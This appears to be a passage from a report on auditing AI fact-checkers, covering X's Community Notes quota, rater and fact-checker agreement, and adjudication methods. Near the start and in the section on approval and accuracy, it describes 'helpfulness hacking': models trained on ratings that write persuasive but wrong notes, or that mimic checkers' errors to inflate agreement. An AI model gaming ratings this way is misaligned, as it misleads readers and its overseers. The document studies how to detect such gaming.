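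Li and colleagues also warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, much as Wen and colleagues' model did with its arguments. They also expected AI notes to converge on one bland, inoffensive style. CN Grok may still have learned that careful research is the best way to please raters.

### How the quota decides what gets checked

X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day, according to its hit rate:

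hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + needs more ratings)

X calculates an AI writer's hit rate over its last 100 notes and over its last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict yet. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. A writer below 5% is also limited to the smallest feed, which averages 428 posts a day.

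The limit has a good reason behind it, since volunteers' time is scarce. In June 2026, 54% of the notes that still needed more ratings had fewer than ten. But the limit also rewards choosing claims on which raters will agree. Take an AI writer whose notes are always accurate. Suppose that for every 100 notes on old videos with false captions, 25 reach helpful status and 3 are judged not helpful, while for every 100 notes on election rumours the figures are 6 and 4, because raters split by party. X's rules then give:

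| What the writer covers | Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| **Only old videos** | 22% | 500 |
| **Half videos, half election rumours** | 12% | 110 |
| **Only election rumours** | 2% | 6 |

The writer is equally accurate in all three rows. A writer who covered only election rumours would be almost shut out, but one who also covered videos could check some rumours and keep the full quota. With 450 video notes and 50 election notes a day, the hit rate would be exactly 20%, which is just enough.

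Approval also affects which claims the Community Writer checks, before it affects anything the AI writes. Its Notable Post Model discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed. The model was trained on past posts labelled by whether any note on them had reached helpful status. A post that needed no correction and a false post on which raters deadlocked therefore have the same label, and the model learned to skip both. *Community Notes* (2025) reports an older, similar worry that the scoring algorithm favours topics on which users can agree and may neglect claims that are "verifiably true or false, but contentious".

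### What raters like about AI notes

The Community Writer is successful at winning ratings, as it was built to be. Over four weeks in June 2026, it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes. The low share of ratings is partly due to the Deletion Model, which can remove a note after as few as three ratings.

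Evaluators outside X find a similar advantage. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) studied 24 AI accounts over seven months for the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Of their 31,464 notes, 18.0% reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict either way, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were found helpful. Purnell presents this second comparison as a measure of quality, but it leaves out every note that the algorithm held back because its support came from one side, so it is weak evidence about contested claims.

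Li and Bakker, both at MIT, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Before any adjustment, 18.0% of the human notes reached helpful status, against 13.1% of the AI notes. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore analysed individual ratings. Among politically central raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right. When they recalculated note scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many notes reached helpful status was not statistically significant.

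The reasons raters give are more informative than the scores. Purnell reports how often people who rated a note "not helpful" ticked each complaint. Multiplying by the share of ratings that were "not helpful" (31.8% for AI notes, 35.3% for human ones) gives the complaints as a share of all ratings:

| Complaint, as a share of all ratings | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Incorrect** | 10.1% | 11.2% |
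| **Opinion or speculation** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| **Argumentative or biased** | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| **Note not needed** | 16.1% | 15.0% |

Raters called AI notes incorrect nearly as often as human ones, and the AI's advantage was mostly in tone. Li and Bakker found a similar pattern. Critics of AI notes complained less about bias and poor sources than critics of human notes did, but no less often about errors. Li and Bakker also made one comparison that doesn't depend on X's raters, by looking up the cited websites in a database that grades news sources. The AI's sources had somewhat better records for factual reporting, which counts in its favour, although a note can misread a good source.

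In both studies, the most common complaint about AI notes, or close to it, was that they weren't needed. For example, the AI would correctly identify a meme character but miss that the post was a joke. An audit that graded only accuracy would count such notes as successes.

In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to suggestions from volunteers. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about editing, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. It was also more likely to adopt suggestions that came with links or other checkable evidence.

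Across 285 revisions, whether the adopted suggestions were verifiable did not predict how much a note's helpfulness score improved. Challenges to a draft's main claim were associated with a rise of 0.085, and formatting edits with a rise of 0.081. The sample is small and the result is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if presentation matters to raters about as much as the accuracy of the main claim. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, largely because few people rated them.

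### Accurate notes that never appear

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a specialist bot of the kind that the quota discourages. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, uses the bot to draft notes on posts about US elections and approves the notes before submission.

Her first difficulty was finding the evidence. State and local government websites often block automated visitors. Election officials also answer rumours on Facebook or X, where the bot often cannot retrieve their replies. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information, so it can miss evidence that is already public, however well it reasons.

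The second difficulty was getting accurate notes shown. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press results page, taken while it was updating, as proof that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this. Both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none reached helpful status. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* lists the available evidence, including county records and a federal prosecutor who had looked and found nothing. The status "needs more ratings" suggests that the facts were unclear, but the notes had that status because raters disagreed.

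NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked for the same problem across the whole midterm campaign. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% of the posts NewsGuard identified as making false election claims had no note, and only 13 had one. These figures don't show why coverage was so low. Some posts may have had no proposed note, and others may have had notes that too few people rated.

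Purnell describes a filter that works against notes on contested claims by holding back those whose early support comes mostly from one side, even when a majority of raters like them. He concludes that corrections about wars and politics, which he considers the most valuable, are the least likely to appear. AI writers still did better than people on political topics, with 15.8% of their notes reaching helpful status against 5.7%, so neutral wording seems to help, though Purnell's comparison can't rule out that the AI writers picked easier political claims.

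In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found a second, nonpolitical line of disagreement among raters that the formula's single factor misses. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement along this second line and 11.7% of those with the most. The algorithm records notes with more of this disagreement simply as less helpful.

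A note's status can also change while the facts stay the same. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined notes that X displayed and later withdrew. When the researchers removed ratings from people whose views differed from those of a note's usual supporters, the withdrawn notes' scores rose more than the scores of notes that stayed up.

### How far approval can stand in for accuracy

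There is still a good case for trusting cross-partisan approval. Uscinski objected that fact-checkers may agree only because they share a political bias, and the scoring algorithm is designed to discount that kind of agreement. A false note would need approval from people on opposite sides, who seldom have the same motive to approve it.

Research on human-written notes supports this. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, a team led by the University of California San Diego examined 205 randomly chosen notes about COVID-19 vaccines. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist (CIDRAP, *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*), judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate (ASCP, *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds*, 2024). *Needs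 More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes and professional fact-checkers agree far more often than they disagree.

Raters have stopped some AI errors too. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that wrongly dated a new video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Other AI notes were written as if Donald Trump were no longer president. None of these notes reached helpful status, but screenshots of the Boston note spread, and a US senator repeated its claim.

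The *JAMA* result does not carry over easily to today's AI notes. Its sample came from the first year after December 2022, when people wrote the notes and nobody was training models on the ratings. Vaccine safety also has plenty of authoritative evidence. Miller and colleagues cite the 97% figure as evidence that Community Notes is accurate, but their own evaluation of the Community Writer measures only ratings, statuses, speed and views. Purnell, Li and Bakker, and De and colleagues also take ratings as their main outcome, and none of them had experts check whether the AI's notes were true.

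A measure can become less reliable once people optimise for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of proposed notes are accurate, and that 20% of the accurate notes and 4% of the inaccurate ones reach helpful status. About 98% of the notes shown will then be accurate. Now suppose that training makes every note more appealing, so that 25% of accurate notes and 12% of inaccurate ones reach helpful status. The developers would see an improvement, because the share of notes reaching helpful status would rise from 18.4% to 23.7%, but accuracy among the notes shown would fall to about 95%. Real training might reduce errors instead, but we could not tell which had happened from ratings alone.

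Applying the *JAMA* study's method to a wider sample of AI notes would be a good way to find out. Expert reviewers would need to check notes that never reached helpful status, notes the Deletion Model removed, and drafts the rejectors blocked, without knowing which were which. The public data include the first group, but only the people who run an AI writer can supply all the drafts it never submitted.

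## Measure how reliable the human verdicts are

Expert reviewers could judge the accuracy of AI notes more reliably than volunteer raters can, but experts make mistakes too. Before grading a model against human verdicts, an auditor needs some idea of how often those verdicts are wrong. The verdicts themselves don't show this, so researchers usually measure how often two checkers give the same verdict on the same claim, which is easier.

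### How often professional fact-checkers agree

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared two American sites, Snopes and PolitiFact. They collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used a program to find claims that both sites had checked. Only 749 of Snopes's claims, about 6%, had a match. The sites gave identical ratings on 521 of them, or 69.6%. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

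| Why the ratings differed | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Snopes has extra ratings** | 98 | Snopes can rate an item "Miscaptioned", "Scam" or "Satire" |
| **The sites focused on different things** | 59 | Congress gave itself a 21% pay rise: "False" at Snopes, but "Mostly False" at PolitiFact because office budgets had gone up |
| **The claims only looked alike** | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot (Snopes: "True"); only one person died that day (PolitiFact: "False") |
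| **One site checked earlier** | 13 | The rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack: "Unproven" at Snopes, "False" at PolitiFact three days later |
| **The verdicts conflict** | 1 | Ben Carson said illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship: "Mostly True" at Snopes, "Mostly False" at PolitiFact |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two sites agree very well, with one real contradiction in 749 pairs. That is fair if the question is whether professional fact-checkers dispute each other's facts, but a model trained on their ratings doesn't get the reasons behind them. The same data give 75% agreement if we leave out the 57 pairs in which the sites checked different claims, and 88% if we also leave out the 98 that differ because of Snopes's extra ratings. Merging "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", as many datasets do, gives 74.2%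 across all 749 pairs. An auditor should use the figure that matches how the dataset turned ratings into labels.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Lee and colleagues, who reused Lim's data, report 1,178 articles from PolitiFact, 325 from the *Post*, and 77 claims that two raters judged to be the same across the two outlets. The outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "Half True" or "Mostly False" range.

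Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the same two outlets on Donald Trump's statements as president. PolitiFact had rated 513 of them "Half True" or worse, and 397 of these also appeared in the *Post*'s database. The outlets' ratings of how badly a statement misled correlated at only 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. Markowitz and colleagues report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but this was almost inevitable because the *Post*'s database held only statements it had judged false or misleading, so both outlets had faulted every statement that appeared in both sets. They also searched the *Post*'s database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", and found one. The *Post* may have agreed about the other 63, or may never have checked them.

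Renault, Mosleh and Rand report lower agreement for posts on X in *@Grok Is This True?*. In a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The Grok bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, both significantly below the human rate. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the checkers more often, at rates not significantly different from the human one.

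Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a September 2026 revision of this study, which uses 188 posts and three hired professional checkers. The checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3 agreed with them 57.9% of the time. The gap between these rates was 1.4 points, down from 9.5 before the revision, perhaps because of the larger sample, the version of Grok, or both.

### Why the figures vary

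Researchers can compare two checkers only on claims that both chose to check, and fact-checkers choose mostly false ones. Lee and colleagues found that PolitiFact rated a claim "True" or "Mostly True" in 11% of its articles, and Snopes did so in 29%. Wack and Warren calculate that "True" makes up 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations. The exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true.

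Wack and Warren also looked at 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok about and that Grok had called true or false. Grok called 51.4% of them true. If that is roughly right, about half of what users ask about is true, and we can learn little about how reliable human verdicts are on such claims by comparing professional fact-checkers with each other.

A lopsided mix of verdicts also produces agreement by chance. Two checkers who each label 90% of claims "false" without reading them will agree on 82%, since both say "false" 81% of the time and both say "true" 1% of the time. Two careful checkers who are each right on 90% of claims, and whose mistakes are unrelated, also agree on exactly 82%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for chance:

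κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for the checkers who don't read the claims and 1 for perfect agreement. A draft of Lim's paper gave a kappa of 0.52 for PolitiFact and the *Post*, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017).

Agreement also depends on the rating scale. Wack and Warren had two people read 100 of Grok's replies and record whether Grok had called the post true or false, given a mixed answer, or declined to answer. The two readers agreed on 84% of all the replies, but on 99% of the 72 that both had coded as either true or false. They only had to classify what Grok had written, without checking any facts, so nearly all their disagreement came from deciding which replies counted as "mixed".

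The same thing happens when bots check claims. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings on 52.6% of posts, and that one called a post true and the other false on only 13.6%, so most of their disagreements were milder. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, calls assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and says editors' judgement may shift over the years.

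Fact-checkers can still disagree about vague claims when the only options are true and false. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge claims taken from chatbots' answers to political questions. They were to answer "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted the claim, and "true" otherwise. On the test set of about 300 claims, their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

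The specialists had written down their reasons, and most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether it supported "most". Markowitz and colleagues had the same problem when all four of them checked ten statements. They all agreed on eight. On the other two, one of them believed the statement was false but thought the evidence was too ambiguous to say so.

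The alpha of 0.39 can't be compared directly with the 64.0% on X, because alpha corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Wilde and colleagues chose their test claims so that 20% were unsupported. If the specialists said "false" about 20% of the time, chance alone would give 68% agreement, and an alpha of 0.39 would correspond to raw agreement of about 80%. Comparing two studies of checkers therefore requires the raw agreement, the chance-corrected agreement and the mix of verdicts in each.

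### Checkers can agree and be wrong

Checkers may agree because they share a bias, as Uscinski argued, or because they share sources. For example, PolitiFact's article on the claim about DMX cited the one Snopes had published three days earlier. Low agreement can also mislead, since checkers may disagree about a vague claim without either making a factual mistake.

A verdict that PolitiFact later withdrew shows how a shared source can fail. In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the virus behind COVID-19 "is a man-made virus created in the lab". In *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) rated the claim "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's lowest rating, arguing that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation. Funke cited public health authorities and a group of scientists who had written in *Nature Medicine*. Other checkers who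 consulted the same experts would probably have reached the same verdict.

In May 2021 PolitiFact removed the fact-check from its database. It explained in an editor's note that some of its sources had said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that this claim was now more widely disputed.

Withdrawing the verdict did not establish that Yan was right. The same note calls the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus* (Kim and Kertscher, 2021), published that day, found no hard proof that the virus had come from nature or from a laboratory. It also distinguished Yan's claim that scientists made the virus from the possibility, often confused with it, that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory studying it.

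An auditor who finds this verdict in a dataset should therefore change the label from "false" to "not enough evidence". Changing it to "true" would reward a model for a conclusion that PolitiFact never reached. Kerry's claim about Syria's chemical weapons needs different treatment because later evidence showed it was false.

Withdrawn verdicts identify claims on which a model may have learned an outdated answer. But they are a poor measure of how often checkers are wrong, because a wrong verdict stays in the database if nobody reopens it.

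### What an agreement rate implies about a model

Suppose every claim is plainly true or false. Let *c* be the share of claims the checkers get right, and let *m* now stand for the share the model gets right. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the checkers', both are right on a share *mc* of the claims and both are wrong on a share (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*). With only two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts are always the same, so

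agreement rate = *mc* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*)

Take 1,000 claims and checkers who are right on 90% of them. A model that is right on 95%, with unrelated mistakes, agrees with the checkers on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. Now take a mimic that copies 97% of the checkers' verdicts and gives the opposite verdict on the rest, missing at random:

| Out of 1,000 claims | Model with unrelated mistakes | Mimic |
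|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the checkers and is right** | 855 | 873 |
| **Agrees with the checkers and is wrong** | 5 | 97 |
| **Disagrees with the checkers and is right** | 95 | 3 |
| **Disagrees with the checkers and is wrong** | 45 | 27 |
| **Agreement rate** | 86.0% | 97.0% |
| **Accuracy** | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| **Share of the checkers' 100 errors repeated** | 5% | 97% |

The mimic scores 11 points higher on agreement and 7.4 points lower on accuracy. The two models differ most clearly in the share of the checkers' errors they repeat. A model whose mistakes are unrelated to the checkers' should be wrong equally often whether the checkers were right or wrong. The first model is wrong 5% of the time in both cases, with 45 mistakes on the 900 claims the checkers got right and 5 on the 100 they got wrong. The mimic is wrong on 3% of the claims the checkers got right and 97% of those they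 got wrong.

An auditor who has a good estimate of the checkers' accuracy can sometimes put a minimum on this share without identifying a single error. A model can agree with correct verdicts on at most a share *c* of all claims, so any agreement beyond *c* must consist of repeated errors:

share of errors repeated ≥ (agreement rate − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For the mimic, the minimum is (0.97 − 0.90) / 0.10, so it must repeat at least 70% of the errors. Burns and colleagues used the same reasoning to conclude that their strong models were copying mistakes. The formula would also apply to the ClimateCheck classifier, which matched 92.1% of existing labels. If only 90% of those labels were right, the classifier would have to repeat at least 21% of the errors. When the agreement rate is below *c*, the formula gives no useful minimum.

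Measuring the share directly requires finding errors in the checkers' verdicts by examining a random sample of claims more thoroughly than the checkers did. The sample must include claims on which the model and the checkers agree, because any errors the model repeats are among them. It must also be fairly large, because a sample of 100 claims would contain only about ten errors by these checkers. If a model repeated six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 31% to 83%. Ten errors are enough to identify a model that repeats nearly all of the checkers' errors, but too few to measure intermediate shares.

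### When the model and the checkers share mistakes

In practice, a model's mistakes are probably rarely unrelated to the checkers', since both often rely on the same news reports. Suppose that 60 of the checkers' 100 errors came from misleading documents, and that the model uses the same documents and makes the same 60 errors. On the other 940 claims it is wrong 5% of the time, as before. It now repeats 62 of the 100 errors, agrees with the checkers on 91.7% of claims and is right on 89.3%.

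This model repeats most of the checkers' errors without copying their verdicts. As with Kerry's claim, shared documents can explain shared mistakes, so an auditor still has to change which documents the model can access to find out whether it copies.

The agreement formula needs one more term to cover such cases:

agreement rate = *mc* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*) + 2 × covariance

The covariance is the share of claims on which both are right, minus the share *mc* expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For the misled model it is about 5 percentage points, which adds about 10 points to the agreement rate. Wack and Warren likewise note that agreement between Grok and a second AI model, Perplexity's Sonar, overstates how often Grok is right where both models err in the same direction. Sonar agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding claims Sonar could not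 settle.

Shared mistakes also make it hard to interpret the figures for Grok and the human checkers on X. If the checkers had given only true-or-false verdicts, were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, their 64% agreement with each other would mean that each was right on about 76% of posts. Even a perfect model would then agree with each checker on only about 76% of posts. But checkers with similar training and sources may share mistakes, and would then agree with each other more often than with an equally accurate outsider. So Grok's lower agreement with the checkers does not prove that it was less accurate than they were. The 76% is only a rough illustration, because at least the revised version of the study used three ratings, including "uncertain".

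### Estimating errors without an answer key

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in medicine, where doctors often have to judge a test without knowing for certain which patients are ill. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate the right answers and each judge's error rates together. Applied to fact-checking, their method works like this:

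1. Guess the answer to each claim, for example by taking the majority verdict.
2. Estimate how often each judge departs from these answers, separately for true and false claims.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the judges who now look more reliable.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

For true-or-false verdicts, the method generally needs at least three judges, who must do better than chance. It also assumes that, among claims with the same true answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another judge's mistake more likely.

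The method in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) requires only two judges, provided there are two groups of cases. An auditor might use a model and a team of checkers as the judges, with claims from politicians' speeches as one group and claims from viral posts as the other. The six unknowns are two error rates for each judge and the share of true claims in each group. Each group supplies three independent figures, because the shares of the four possible pairs of verdicts must add up to 100%. Together, the two groups supply six figures, just enough to solve for the six unknowns.

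This works only if the share of true claims differs between the two groups and each judge's error rates are the same in both. The second condition is doubtful here, since a speech and a doctored photograph are not equally hard to check. Hui and Walter also assume that the judges make their mistakes independently of each other.

A mimic breaks this last assumption, and the results can be badly wrong. Suppose an auditor applies Dawid and Skene's method to the checkers who are right on 90% of claims, the mimic that copies 97% of their verdicts, and a second team of checkers who are also right on 90% but make unrelated mistakes. With enough claims, the estimated accuracies would be:

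| | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **First team of checkers** | 90% | 100% |
| **Mimic** | 87.6% | 97% |
| **Second team of checkers** | 90% | 82% |

The method searches for a set of answers that would make the three judges' mistakes unrelated, and the first team's verdicts meet that condition perfectly. The mimic departs from those verdicts at random, and the second team matches them on 82% of claims. The method therefore treats the first team's verdicts as the truth and counts every disagreement between the teams as the second team's mistake. Later versions of these methods allow for related mistakes but need more judges or further assumptions. The auditor could reveal the problem by including some claims they already know the answers to, since the first team would get about one in ten of them wrong.

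## Re-examine the claims on which model and checkers disagree

Careful checking takes a lot of work, so an auditor looking for the checkers' errors can reasonably start with the claims on which the model and the checkers disagree, rather than re-examine every claim. When they disagree on a plain true-or-false claim, exactly one of them must be wrong. Adjudication means examining such a claim afresh and more thoroughly.

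### What disagreements can reveal

Some claims the model and the checkers both get right. A model's accuracy is the share of those claims plus the share that only the model gets right, and the checkers' accuracy is the share of those claims plus the share that only the checkers get right. If we subtract one from the other, the claims both got right cancel out:

model's accuracy − checkers' accuracy = (claims only the model got right − claims only the checkers got right) / all claims

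The disagreements therefore show whether the model or the checkers are more accurate, and by how many percentage points. In the example with 1,000 claims, the accurate model disagrees with the checkers on 140 and is right on 95 of those, so it is 5 points more accurate than the checkers. The mimic disagrees on 30 and is right on 3, so it is 2.4 points less accurate than the checkers.

Disagreements can't show how accurate either of them is, because that depends on how many of the agreed verdicts are wrong. People who re-examine disagreements often assume that none are:

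| | Accurate model | Mimic |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagreements the model wins** | 95 of 140 | 3 of 30 |
| **Difference from the checkers' accuracy** | +5.0 points | −2.4 points |
| **Model's accuracy if all agreed verdicts are right** | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| **Model's real accuracy** | 95.0% | 87.6% |

The assumption barely affects the accurate model, but it adds almost ten points to the mimic's accuracy and puts the mimic in front.

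Medical researchers have made the same mistake when comparing a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against it in guidance to manufacturers, using an example with 220 patients. The two tests disagree on nine patients, and a definitive test shows that the new one was right about eight of them. Among the 211 patients on whom the tests agree, both are wrong about seven. Someone who looked only at the disagreements would count one error for the new test and eight for the old one, but the correct totals are eight for the new test and 15 for the old one.

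The disagreements show that the two tests' overall accuracy on these 220 patients differs by seven errors, or 3.2 points. The FDA says that disagreements can't show how much better the new test is, which is true of the ratio between the error counts and of how well each test does on ill and healthy patients separately.

### How to adjudicate

A good procedure for fact-checking would look like this:

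1. Take all the disagreements, or a random sample if there are too many, and add a random sample of the agreements.
2. Remove anything that shows who gave which verdict, and mix the agreements in with the disagreements.
3. Give the adjudicators more time than the first checkers had, and better sources, including some that neither the checkers nor the model used.
4. Ask at least two adjudicators to judge each claim separately, and to write down a verdict before they read anyone else's argument.
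5. Let them answer "not enough evidence" if the sources don't settle the claim, and "ambiguous" if its wording supports more than one verdict.
6. Show them the arguments for each verdict, rewritten in the same style, and record whether they change their minds and why.
7. Scale the results up to the full set of claims, separately for agreements and disagreements.

Adjudicators need the option of "ambiguous" because a forced choice turns their doubts into errors. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, showed in simulations that forcing panels of doctors to answer yes or no can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. An auditor shouldn't just drop the ambiguous claims either. The FDA suggests calculating results twice, counting unclear cases one way and then the other. Suppose adjudicators decide 82 of the accurate model's 140 disagreements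 for the model and 38 for the checkers, and call 20 ambiguous. The model's lead is then 6.4 points if all 20 count for the model and 2.4 points if all 20 count for the checkers.

The sample of agreements can be fairly small. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, give an invented example in which two medical tests sort 3,000 specimens into four groups, two where the tests agree and two where they disagree. They re-test 200 specimens from each group with a perfect test and weight each result by the size of its group. The new test detects 95.6% of real cases, although comparing it with the old test had suggested 90%. Reaching the same precision without sorting the specimens would have taken about 1,450 re-tests instead of 800.

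Now suppose an auditor re-examines all the disagreements in the 1,000-claim example and 200 of each model's agreements with the checkers. The auditor would find about one wrong verdict among the accurate model's 200 agreements and about 20 among the mimic's. At that 10% rate, the mimic shares 97 errors with the checkers across its 970 agreements, so its estimated accuracy falls from 97.3% to the correct 87.6%.

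The same sample shows how many of the checkers' errors the model repeats:

share of errors repeated = shared errors / (shared errors + disagreements the model wins)

With 200 agreements, the 95% confidence interval for this share would run from about 1% to 20% for the accurate model and from about 95% to 98% for the mimic. These intervals assume that the adjudicators are always right.

### Who wins the disagreements

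*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) describes an early and much-quoted experiment of this kind. It tested SAFE, which uses a language model to split a long answer into single facts and check each one with Google searches. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements, according to the technology site VentureBeat. Even if the annotators were right in all of the other 24, SAFE was about 15 percentage points more accurate overall, or between 9 and 19 points allowing for the small sample.

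Wei and colleagues judged the 100 disagreements themselves. Both they and SAFE searched the whole web, while the annotators had worked from Wikipedia, so some of SAFE's wins may come from better sources rather than better judgement. A misleading page could also have led both SAFE and the researchers to the same wrong verdict.

The paper called SAFE's performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that this seemed to mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". According to ForkLog, he added that he couldn't find out much about the human annotators on a quick read. VentureBeat agreed that SAFE needed a comparison with expert fact-checkers. Marcus's objection is fair, but it concerns whether the result applies to professionals. The experiment still shows that agreement with these annotators was a poor measure of SAFE's accuracy, because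 the annotators were wrong in most of the disagreements.

Models are not always right when they disagree with human checkers. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a similar check on a different task, deciding whether a text argues for or against something. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 disagreements with OpenAI's o3-mini and in 13 of 31 with GPT-4o. The paper notes that it is unknown how often annotators and models were wrong together, but suggests such cases are rare because agreed cases are probably easier. That may be true of the models it tested, but a model that mimics checkers agrees with them on most of their errors.

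### Correcting the labels can change the ranking

Adjudication can also change which model looks best. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues assembled 1,749 examples from 14 fact-verification benchmarks, where the task is to decide whether a document supports a statement. Four language models checked every example. In about 40% of them, at least one model contradicted the human label. AI judges then discarded the cases in which the model's reasoning was incomplete or faulty, which left 344 for people to read. Two of the researchers read each one, taking about four minutes on average:

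| What the researchers decided | Examples |
|---|---|
| **The label was wrong** | 117 |
| **The example was ambiguous** | 159 |
| **The model was wrong** | 68 |

Many of the ambiguous examples depend on what a reader is expected to know. In one, the statement mentions the "Red Devils" and the document mentions "United". A reader who knows that both can mean Manchester United may find the statement supported, while another reader may not. The two researchers reading each example initially agreed only 52.4% of the time, so they reviewed many of their disagreements in a second round.

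They corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples to create a benchmark called ClearFacts. The ambiguous examples went into a separate collection, GrayFacts. Scores rose for every model they compared, and the order changed. The scores here are macro F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported statements and has a maximum of 100:

| | Score before | Score on ClearFacts | Rank among nine models |
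|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st, unchanged |
| **MiniCheck** | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |
| **o1** | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
| **R1-Qwen2.5 32B** | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th to 3rd |
| **R1-Llama3.3 70B** | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th to 4th |

MiniCheck is a small model trained specifically for fact verification. It seemed better than o1, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI, when both were scored with the original labels, but it is four points behind with the new ones.

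The selection of examples may explain part of this change. People read an example only if one of the four language models had contradicted its label. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but two of them came from OpenAI, and o1 may well judge examples similarly to them. Nobody looked for wrong labels that only MiniCheck had contradicted. A fairer procedure would re-examine every example whose label any ranked model contradicted, along with a random sample of the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the examples they didn't inspect may contain more errors.

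The selection also helps explain why three models did worse than random guessing on GrayFacts, where the researchers kept the original labels. MiniCheck scored 30.9, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, and o1 scored 9.4. Low scores are expected on examples chosen because capable models contradicted their labels. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks also follow slightly different conventions for unclear cases. If so, a model could score better on those cases by learning to mimic each dataset's annotators.

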